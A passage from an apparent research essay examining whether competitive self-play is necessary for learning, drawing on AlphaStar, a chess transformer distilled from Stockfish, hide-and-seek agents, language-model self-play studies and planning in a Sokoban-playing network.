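The last column measures how well a league does when it plays its best mixture of agents, so a league with an obvious weakness scores badly. Exploiters made a large difference to this score. This fits the theory of deviation coverage, which holds that a main agent is unlikely to learn to counter a strange strategy until an opponent uses it in training. The size of the effect is less certain, because the test opponents included early agents from a full league, which probably resembled the rivals that the full league had trained against.

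With plain self-play, the agent instead forgot how to beat strategies it had stopped meeting. Its rating of 1519 was close to the 1540 for a mixture of self-play and games against past versions, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. StarCraft II has many cycles of strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. The full league contained around three million such cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

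All of these variants had an adversary, so they show that the choice of adversary matters, but not that one is necessary. The games against humans also don't measure the worst case, because AlphaStar played anonymously and its opponents couldn't study it and come back with a plan. Similarly, in Go, attackers later found serious weaknesses in superhuman programs trained by self-play.

### How far the records alone can go

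Simple imitation may not be the best use of human records, because it ignores who won. To make better use of them, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained agents on 1.4 million StarCraft II games with offline reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent estimates from past results which situations lead to wins, and learns to favour actions that lead to those situations. During training, the agents played only to have their strength measured.

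| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat | 1000 |
| AlphaStar's 2019 imitation agent, retrained to play all races | 1171 |
| New imitation agent | 1380 |
| New imitation agent, tuned further on top players' games | 1485 |
| Best offline agent | 1578 |
| AlphaStar after the full league | 2968 |

Better tuning alone made imitation about 200 points stronger, so the 2019 comparison somewhat understated what imitation can do. Using the game results added roughly another 100 to 200 points. The best offline agents won at least 90% of their games against the 2019 imitation agent in the table, but remained nearly 1,400 points behind the league-trained AlphaStar. The league also used several orders of magnitude more computation and trained a separate network for each race, so the gap is not due only to removing the adversary.

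The offline agents could improve on the human data once, but not repeatedly. When Mathieu and colleagues let an agent keep updating both its play and its estimates of who would win, its win rate rose and then fell. They also tried training an agent on the results of a search, as AlphaGo Zero does, but it ended up repeating a few actions that it greatly overrated. They think the search was picking actions that rarely or never appear in the data, for which the agent's estimates are unreliable.

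When AlphaGo Zero overrates a move in self-play, it plays the move, loses, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try the move, so it has no way to find out that it was wrong. One benefit of self-play is therefore that it produces data on the learner's own mistakes. In principle, this doesn't require an adaptive opponent, since a strong fixed bot would also defeat an overrated attack.

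Variety in the records also seems to matter. An imitation agent trained on all the games won 84% of the time against the built-in bot. One trained only on games by much better players won 65%, and one trained only on those players' wins won 51%. The best agent, trained on all the games and then further on the best players' wins, won 89%. Weaker players' games may help because they show more kinds of trouble and how to get out of it, but the selected sets were also far smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

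### How good is the chess transformer?

Human game records are limited by the skill of the players. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess transformer on much better data, Stockfish 16's evaluations of every legal move in about 530 million distinct positions. They presented the positions in shuffled order, with no opponent and no increase in difficulty.

A network with 270 million parameters rated 2299 in a tournament among the programs, well above the 2025 of a network with 9 million. The larger network also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. It wasn't simply remembering positions, because few of the puzzles began from a position in its training data.

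The transformer is about 414 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. Stockfish's rating of 2713 comes mostly from games against other programs, and the transformer rates only 2299 against programs. The transformer's higher rating of 2895 comes from games against humans, so it isn't a fair comparison with Stockfish's. On the usual Elo formula, the transformer would score around 8% in a match against its teacher.

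Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why it does so much worse against programs than against people:

- Few humans on the site play against bots, so the two groups' ratings may not line up.
- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but programs play on. The transformer sees only the current position, and when several moves all look certain to win, it may switch between plans and let the win slip.
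- It makes occasional tactical blunders. Strong human players who studied its games found that it likes risky sacrifices, which people often fail to refute. Programs refute them, and most of its losses to programs came down to one such mistake.

A move that is good enough against a player's usual opponents can lose to an opponent who calculates precisely. Search helps because it checks for a refutation before the program plays the move.

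The transformer plays without search, with one small exception. When it estimates that each of its five best moves has more than a 99% chance of winning, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and then plays Stockfish's choice. This helps it finish games it is already winning, but doesn't explain how it reached the winning position.

Networks trained by self-play give no clear verdict on which kind of training is better:

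| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's position-judging network | No | 1992 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero's position-judging network | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 |

Without search, the transformer beats AlphaZero's network and loses to Leela's. These networks differ in size, design and amount of training, so we can't infer the effect of self-play from the table. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a later transformer that the Leela team published in 2024, outperformed their own model at a similar size while using less computation.

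### What made the chess labels useful

Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on Stockfish's output. One learned the value of each move, one the value of each position, and one only the best move. Given the same number of examples, the two that learned values were about equally strong, and both were roughly 250 points stronger than the one that learned only best moves.

The network that learned the values of positions did just as well without judgements of bad moves, even though those judgements show how to punish an opponent's blunders. Amateur games already contain plenty of blunders, and knowing how good each resulting position is may be enough. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that learning the teacher's preferences among all moves, instead of only its top choice, would also close most of the gap.

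Covering many different positions was more important. In ordinary chess records, the same opening positions appear again and again. The small network solved 49.9% of puzzles when training followed these natural frequencies and 83.3% when every distinct position had equal weight. Strengthening the teacher by giving Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move left the puzzle score about the same.

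The small network's training still hadn't prepared it well for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start but leaves most of the rules intact. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Where did the adversary go?

The release notes for Stockfish 14 and 19 suggested that the transformer's teacher had learned partly from Leela's self-play games, and more direct evidence confirms it. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had switched that day to a network trained on Leela's data. The release notes for Stockfish 16 also mention the "ongoing utilization of Leela's data".

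So the transformer did depend on self-play, through its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues' account omits Leela's data, so it fits Stockfish's earliest neural networks, from 2020, but not the later ones. In the chess-programming forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, a contributor says that one Stockfish network was trained mostly on unprocessed Leela data, plus some games that Stockfish played against itself. A forum post is weaker evidence than a release note, but it supports the same conclusion. Some human-written knowledge may also have reached the labels, since Stockfish kept its handwritten evaluation until version 16.1.

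Strong chess doesn't require self-play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an evaluation function that people had largely written by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes such programs as already superhuman but so closely fitted to chess that moving them to another problem took a lot of human work.

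Deep Blue played superhuman chess without training by self-play, but this doesn't show that chess skill can arise without any adversary. Deep Blue chose moves by searching through its opponent's possible replies, and its handwritten rules drew on centuries of games between people.

Ruoss and colleagues could have removed self-play more thoroughly by taking their labels from Stockfish 11, the last major version before Stockfish added a neural network, which already played far better than any human. I expect the student would be weaker, but perhaps not by much, because more accurate labels had helped it only a little. Every label would still depend on the opponent's possible replies, because Stockfish 11 also searches.

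So part of the knowledge in the transformer's teacher, Stockfish, came from self-play. Human games and Stockfish's search supplied the range of positions, and the student's own training did not use an adaptive curriculum. The main drawback of learning this way is that it limits how strong the student can become. Ruoss and colleagues note that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student that is much better.

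### Hide-and-seek against curiosity

Go, StarCraft II and chess are contests, so it isn't surprising that contests are good practice for them. A harder test is whether competition teaches skills that are useful for something else. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated hide-and-seek.

Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders score 1 if they are all hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. The seekers can't move during the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can push objects and lock them in place, but get no reward for doing so.

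The two sides went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them.
5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had found a trick that surprised the researchers. They climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
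6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

Each stage changed the problem that the other team had to solve, which is what Leibo and colleagues mean by an autocurriculum. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with curiosity-style rewards, which reward an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe. Curiosity therefore worked best when the researchers specified what the reward should count, which they didn't have to do with competition.

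They then trained the agents further on each of five new tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and with curiosity-driven agents.

| Task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Find the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
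| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as agents trained from scratch, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most striking, because the hiders had practiced building shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think that the agents had learned skills in a form too tangled to reuse, and that the gains on other tasks came from better representations of what they saw.

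More competition didn't reliably help either. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning. But on tasks that involved moving objects, first-stage agents, which had never used a tool, did about as well as those from later stages. First-stage agents were also very good at remembering the boxes, but later ones lost that ability, as can happen when the contest stops rewarding a skill.

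Self-play mainly contributed an adaptive curriculum here, but that curriculum also depended on a varied environment. When Baker and colleagues kept the competition but removed the walls, the random starting positions, and the variation in teams and boxes, only two of the six stages appeared. All six returned when they restored the variation in walls and starting positions, even with one hider, one seeker, and a fixed number of boxes.

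The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of the curriculum, which is the comparison that would matter most. Curiosity rewards don't provide a sequence of shelters to break into or seekers to keep out, so switching to them removes both. To test them separately, one could save the seekers from each stage and train new hiders against them in order. These hiders would face the same rising difficulty, but their opponents would no longer be learning from them. If the new hiders still went through all the original hiders' stages, opponents that learn would have been needed only to create the curriculum.

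## How much do language models gain from competing, rather than from games?

Researchers can separate the effect of an adversary from the effect of the curriculum by training copies of the same language model on a contest, a cooperative game or ordinary problems, then giving every copy the same tests. The experiments so far used GPT-3.5 and models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's leading models. Most of the tests cover mathematics and science, so they measure whether competition improves general reasoning and provide only indirect evidence about theory of mind and foresight.

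### Training a model against itself

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three zero-sum games. Tic-tac-toe is another name for noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and in Simple Negotiation two players trade resources that each values differently. The training repeats these steps:

1. The training program picks a game and has one model play both seats. A prompt tells the model which player it is.
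2. At each turn, the model reads the state of the game as text, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a move.
3. When the game is over, the winner's seat scores 1 and the loser's −1. A draw scores 0.
4. For each seat, the program subtracts a running average of that seat's recent results in that game. The remainder is called the advantage.
5. If the advantage is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that seat more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely. The updated model then plays both sides of the next games.

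If the first player at tic-tac-toe has been averaging 0.3, training subtracts that average from each result, so a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. This keeps the model from getting credit for moving first. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, 400 training updates on the three games raised scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, although the games contained no benchmark questions. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, played against itself.

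| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation every time, but as with AlphaGo Zero, the comparison changes several things at once. The self-play model learned from its own mistakes and from losses as well as wins, while the imitating model trained only on another model's wins. The imitated games were also contests, so imitation didn't remove the adversary from the data.

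The gains were also much larger for the three base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Part of their gain may come from learning to answer questions properly. Results on games support this. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of games on average across six games, three of which weren't used in training. Self-play raised this to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play. At Pig Dice, a game of chance, the base model won 0.2% of the time, the instruction-tuned model 97.6% and the self-play model 99.8%. The base model's jump probably comes from learning to follow the rules of the game rather than learning strategy.

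Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits that the trained model showed both in games and in its answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers. Both habits help against an opponent, but people also learn them from ordinary exercises.

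### What an adaptive opponent adds

Liu and colleagues tested whether the opponent had to improve by training a model against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. When the opponent was another language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, gaining less than it did from self-play. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% after 16 updates to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, the learner's win rate against a copy of itself from 16 updates earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

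Part of the difference comes from the variance of the results. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a model that wins with probability p has results with variance 4p(1 − p). When the model always loses, the variance is 0, and the results can't be used to tell good play from bad. The variance is highest, at 1, when the model wins half its games. Self-play automatically keeps the win rate near half, while a beginner facing a strong fixed opponent loses almost every game and has almost nothing to learn from.

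This doesn't explain why progress stopped later, because the variance is still 0.94 at a win rate of 62.5%. Liu and colleagues think the learner had found tricks that worked specifically against Gemini. That is plausible, but ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, so the plateau in reasoning scores is better evidence.

These runs show that an opponent that keeps pace with the learner is more useful than one that doesn't. They don't isolate the effect of competition, because the games against Mistral and Gemini were competitive too. The random player wasn't an adversary, but using it in place of a capable opponent also made the games easy and mostly meaningless. Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work.

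Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *MARSHAL*, using expert programs as the fixed opponents. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length, and scored it on a scale where 0 is the worst performance they observed and 100 is the best possible. A model that practised tic-tac-toe against a search program scored 88 against that program when it moved first, compared with 75 for a model trained by self-play. But it did worse than the self-play model at Connect Four (20 vs. 31 when moving first) and at a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi (35 vs. 50). At tic-tac-toe against a stronger version of the search program, it did worse than the self-play model when moving first but better when moving second.

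In the same experiment with Kuhn poker, the model trained against an equilibrium player and then scored 0 on every other game. An equilibrium player is a poor training opponent because many different choices earn the same on average against it, just as all three throws average 0 against uniform play in rock-paper-scissors. But the zeros probably reflect a breakdown in the model's output more than bad strategy. The model lost every game of tic-tac-toe, though even random legal moves should earn an occasional draw. In this set-up, a badly formatted answer loses the game at once, so a model that stopped producing valid moves would get these scores. If that happened, the result is little evidence about what models learn from an adaptive opponent.

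### Competition against cooperation

Yuan and colleagues also come closest to testing competition against cooperation. They trained three specialist models, each on one game, using the same method and number of updates. Two played competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. The third played Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game in which two players share a score and each sees only the other's cards. A fourth model trained on all three games.

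They then tested the models on seven mathematics and science benchmarks in three ways: alone, in a debate where copies of the model argue opposing sides, and in AutoGen, a system where copies work on a problem together.

| Training | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
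| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

When the models worked alone, the cooperative specialist, trained on Hanabi, scored between the two competitive specialists. If competition were the important ingredient, both competitive specialists should have beaten it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training helps most in AutoGen. The debate scores fit that conclusion by a margin of about one point. The AutoGen scores fit it less well, since the Kuhn poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist.

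Differences this small may not mean anything. The tic-tac-toe specialist's lead of 1.49 points over the Hanabi specialist comes entirely from AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, where they scored 77.5 and 65.0, a difference of five problems. On the other six benchmarks, the Hanabi specialist was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. One of those six, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one problem moves a model's AIME score by 3.3 points. If we treat the problems as a random sample, AMC and AIME alone give each model's overall average a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise than that because they answer the same problems. But the results tables give one score per model with no error bars, and a second training run could easily reverse the order of the specialists.

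All three specialists beat the untrained model in all three settings. This is weak evidence that practising either kind of game helps, because all nine comparisons rely on the same few measurements of the untrained model.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on only the two competitive games, leaving out Hanabi, the cooperative one. It scored 75.24 in debate and 80.34 in AutoGen, compared with 75.96 and 82.15 for the model trained on all three. They take the larger drop in AutoGen as proof that cooperative tasks require cooperative training. However, the Kuhn poker specialist reached 81.54 in AutoGen without cooperative training, and more than half of the 1.81-point drop comes from two AIME problems. Leaving out Hanabi also gave the model fewer kinds of game to learn from.

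Performance on the games themselves is more informative. In Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game with a maximum score of 4, the untrained model averaged 1.20 and the Hanabi specialist 2.22. The tic-tac-toe specialist, which had never practised cooperating, averaged 2.02. Competitive training therefore improved the Hanabi score by about 80% as much as cooperative training did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as the Hanabi specialist was hardly better at tic-tac-toe than the untrained model.

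A good part of the transfer from tic-tac-toe to Mini Hanabi came from learning to keep answers short, rather than from broader skills taught by competition. Training included a small penalty for long answers, and a player whose answer runs too long loses the game. When Yuan and colleagues trained the tic-tac-toe specialist without that penalty, it lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games through overlong answers, up from 9.6%, and about 60% of its improvement at Mini Hanabi disappeared.

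### Splitting the gain

A game gives a model worked reasoning, variety, a clear score and an opponent all at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate some of these in *GAMESMITH*. They had a language model write 26 new two-player zero-sum games and added them to the three that Liu and colleagues had used. Changes to the rules, board sizes and notation turned these 29 games into 336 variants.

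In the first stage of training, distillation, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, self-play, the smaller model played against itself and learned from the results. For comparison, Li and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, using the same amount of text. The scores below are averages over 13 benchmarks.

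| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Three games | All the games | All the games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total. Distilling solutions to ordinary problems would have produced 15.3 of those points, or 79%. Using the full set of games instead of ordinary problems added 1.7 points, and self-play added the last 2.4. By this accounting, most of the gain came from copying the reasoning of a stronger teacher model, which could have shown it just as well without a game. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the teacher's moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below the model's starting score.

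This accounting slightly undervalues games. Li and colleagues built the non-game data from eight collections of problems with known answers and kept only the teacher's correct solutions, while the games needed no answer key. Although 43% of the non-game data was competition mathematics, the model trained on the full set of games did better at mathematics, by 45.7 to 40.6. Li and colleagues suggest this is because scoring in many of the new games involves arithmetic. If they are right, the content of the games mattered here, and a single-player puzzle with the same arithmetic might have worked too.

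The advantage of games doesn't extend to Mistral-Nemo. The model scored 5.8 points higher when trained on non-game problems than on the full set of games, and distilling only the three original games made it slightly worse. Self-play then added 0.9 points, but the model was still nearly five points behind the version trained on non-game problems.

The contribution of self-play is also uncertain. Li and colleagues chose the best of several checkpoints for the self-play models but used the final weights of the distilled ones, which favours self-play. The gain also depended on how the algorithm estimated the advantage. With the older running-average method, and the same games and starting model, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the scores of GLM-4-9B and Mistral-Nemo. The newer method also uses results from similar games, which helps when a model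 meets each game only a few times. Both methods train against an equally competitive opponent, so their results differ because of how well the model learned from the games' outcomes. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the newer method stayed above the starting score at every checkpoint, so choosing the best checkpoint doesn't explain all of its gain.

Variety had a clearer effect. With the amount of text held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after distillation on 4 families of games and 63.5 after distillation on 23. Variety also kept self-play informative. When the model trained on the three original games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25%, because two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe. On the larger set, it fell from 7% to 5%. Hide-and-seek depended on variety in the same way.

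Self-play made only a modest difference even to how well the model played games. On game variants it had never seen, the distilled Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7% of its best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5% after.

Li and colleagues write that the annotated problems have no further use after distillation, whereas games can keep supplying rewards. But those problems have known answers, so reinforcement learning can reward a model for solving them. Using that training as the second stage would show whether the last 2.4 points came from facing an opponent or just from more practice with feedback.

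### One negotiation, three rewards

Tic-tac-toe and Hanabi differ in much more than whether the players cooperate. Liao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the same game, a negotiation over books, hats and balls, and changing the reward. Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the other player's items. Suppose a deal gives one player items worth 6 to it and the other player items worth 4. Both score 10 in the cooperative version (λ = 1). They score 6 and 4 in the semi-competitive version (λ = 0), and 2 and −2 in the strictly competitive version (λ = −1). If they fail to agree, both score 0.

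Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games in each of up to ten rounds of training. After each round, they trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They then paid people to play with the trained models.

| Version | Average score with a copy | Average score with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
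| Strictly competitive | Always 0 | Few games reached agreement |

The average score in the strictly competitive version is 0 by definition, so Liao and colleagues tested that model against GPT-4 and found no improvement. In early trials with humans, about 95% of games ended without a deal. The copies had settled on their own convention of listing the items the other player should get in their final proposals, so they could complete deals only with each other.

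Self-play therefore worked well when the players shared a goal and failed when their goals were fully opposed, the reverse of what the history of Go and chess would suggest. But in a strictly competitive negotiation, talk is useless between fully rational players, because each should ignore anything the other wants it to believe. Each player can also guarantee itself 0 by refusing every deal, and any deal that gives one player more than 0 gives the other less than 0. So two perfect players would gain nothing by agreeing, and a model can't learn much about bargaining from this game.

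The training rule also differed. Few strictly competitive games produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept dialogues that ended in a deal worth 0. This partly rewarded reaching a deal, whether or not the deal helped the player. The failure is therefore poor evidence that models learn poorly from competition.

In the other two versions, the models mostly learned to finish the game. The copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games before training, and in 91% of cooperative games and 96% of semi-competitive ones afterwards. When Liao and colleagues looked only at semi-competitive games with humans that ended in a deal, scores no longer rose with more rounds of training. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but there was no sign it had become a better bargainer.

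Most of the gain could come from imitation. After training on 300 human dialogues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 in semi-competitive games with humans, up from 0.7. Two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Learning to finish a game makes better use of abilities that a model already has. To find out whether self-play does more than this, researchers can give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so training that raises its success rate to 50% helps a lot on a single attempt but barely changes the result over 100. If the model could never solve the problem before training, any success afterwards is a new ability.

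Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on Absolute Zero Reasoner, a method in which one model both writes programming problems and solves them. The trained models did better than the originals when both had few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the originals did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that self-play made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without enabling them to solve many new ones.

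Chae and colleagues also argue formally that this kind of training can't produce a solution to which the original model assigns zero probability. That limit is weak in practice, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, in which brilliant games were possible but extremely unlikely, and self-play made them routine. Training still has to last long enough, and stay varied enough, to find rare solutions and build on them.

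The evidence is narrow. Chae and colleagues tested one method, which uses a problem-setter instead of a rival player, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Liu, Li and their colleagues report gains for single attempts, which could reflect either a new ability or more reliable use of an old one.

Chae and colleagues also found that matching difficulty to the learner isn't always enough. They changed the problem-setter's reward so that it was highest for problems the solver got right half the time, which should be ideal according to the variance formula, but final accuracy fell by 2%.

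### The missing control

None of these experiments compares competitive self-play with a cooperative or single-agent curriculum of the same difficulty. A good version would start from one model and one family of games, and train it in three ways:

- Competitive: two copies play for opposed rewards.
- Cooperative: two copies play with the same pieces and the same hidden information, but share one score.
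- Single-agent: one copy solves puzzles built from positions in those games, and a program checks its answers.

All three models would need the same number of updates, similar amounts of text, equally frequent feedback and the same chance of success. Competitive self-play keeps the win rate near 50% by itself, but cooperating copies may soon reach the maximum score, so the experimenter would have to make the games or puzzles harder as the model improved. The game would also have to be worth playing under every reward, which rules out the negotiation over books and hats.

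A fourth group could help separate adaptation from competition. It would play against opponents saved from the competitive run, in the order they were saved, as in the test suggested for hide-and-seek.

The single-agent version could still involve an adversary if the program that checks the answers searches an opponent's replies. Puzzles about hidden information, such as working out a partner's cards from a hint, would avoid this.

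Besides mathematics benchmarks, the tests should include opponents trained to exploit each frozen model, unfamiliar partners, and games that none of the models had practised. An adversary is most likely to matter when another player looks for the model's mistakes. If the competitive model were better only against the exploiters, it would have learned robustness from competition. Better results with new partners and on ordinary problems as well would make the case for a broader benefit much stronger.

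Such an experiment is feasible. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in about 25 hours on eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. At that rate, training the three main versions five times each would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 14,000 for all of Li and colleagues' experiments. The repetitions would matter most, because differences of one or two points between single runs can't settle the question.

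## Can planning become strong without an opponent?

In Go, StarCraft and negotiation, the opponent is part of the task, so a learner that trains alone still faces one when tested. Planning is easier to separate from competition. For example, a removal firm has to work out the order in which to load a van, but no opponent is trying to make the plan fail.

Computers could plan in settings without an opponent long before they could learn to. A classical planner is a hand-written program that takes a description of the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It isn't trained, so it needs no adversarial training signal. This leaves open whether a program can learn to plan from its own experience without an opponent.

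### One push too early

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. In the position below, # is a wall, p is the player, a and b are boxes, and t is a target.

```
######
# b t#
#   a#
#   p#
#   t#
######
```

Box a is one push from the upper target and two from the lower one. Suppose each box placed on a target adds 1 to the score, finishing the level adds 10, and each step subtracts 0.1. Pushing box a up adds 1 immediately but leaves the box in a corner, where the player can't get behind it to move it again. Box b can only slide along the top wall, because pushing it down would require the player to stand inside the wall. The only target on that wall is taken, so the level can no longer be finished. If the game runs to a limit of 120 steps, the total is 1 − 12 = −11.

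The player solves the level by walking round to the upper target, pushing box a down twice, then walking to the left of box b and pushing it right twice. This takes 13 steps and earns 12 − 1.3 = 10.7. Placing box b first would also lose the level, because the player could no longer get above box a.

A learner can discover this by trial and error, which researchers call model-free learning. The network estimates how much reward is still to come. After the early push, the rewards are much worse than the estimate, so training lowers the estimate for positions like this one and makes the push less likely.

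The alternative is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what each action will do. The learner tries the upward push inside the model, finds no way to finish from there, and rejects the move without making the mistake in the real game. With either method, the penalty comes from the rules of the puzzle.

### Do trial-and-error learners really plan?

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network has a memory and runs through its layers several times before each move, but it has no world model or built-in search. After a billion steps of trial and error, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. For comparison, they also trained an agent designed around an explicit model of the game, and it solved 84%.

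A network could in principle do this with a large stock of rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this one did by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. The classifiers predicted, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Before the agent made these moves, the predictions already formed routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when one was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

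Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent was using these routes. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target, each with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of the walking levels and push the box the long way in 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively.

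Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard hard levels and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits to a box's direction worked only 49.3% of the time, partly because they often failed when the new direction would have left the box stuck. The figure was 82.5% when success with any of the three other directions was enough.

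*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the planning mechanism and found that 59 of the network's 96 internal channels store planned moves. Erasing the memory in those channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time. When a route reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, which lets another route form.

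Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates alternatives. The 2024 study found no sign that it compares complete plans and picks the best, though with low confidence. The network may instead keep repairing one plan. Either way, it represents its future moves, revises them and acts on them, and it learned to do so without an opponent.

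### Extra time to think

If a network plans, extra time before it acts should help it. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, much like the greedy push in the position above.

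The agent also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps before it moved eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training had rewarded delaying an irreversible move until the plan was ready. So a learner can acquire a kind of caution just from making irreversible mistakes.

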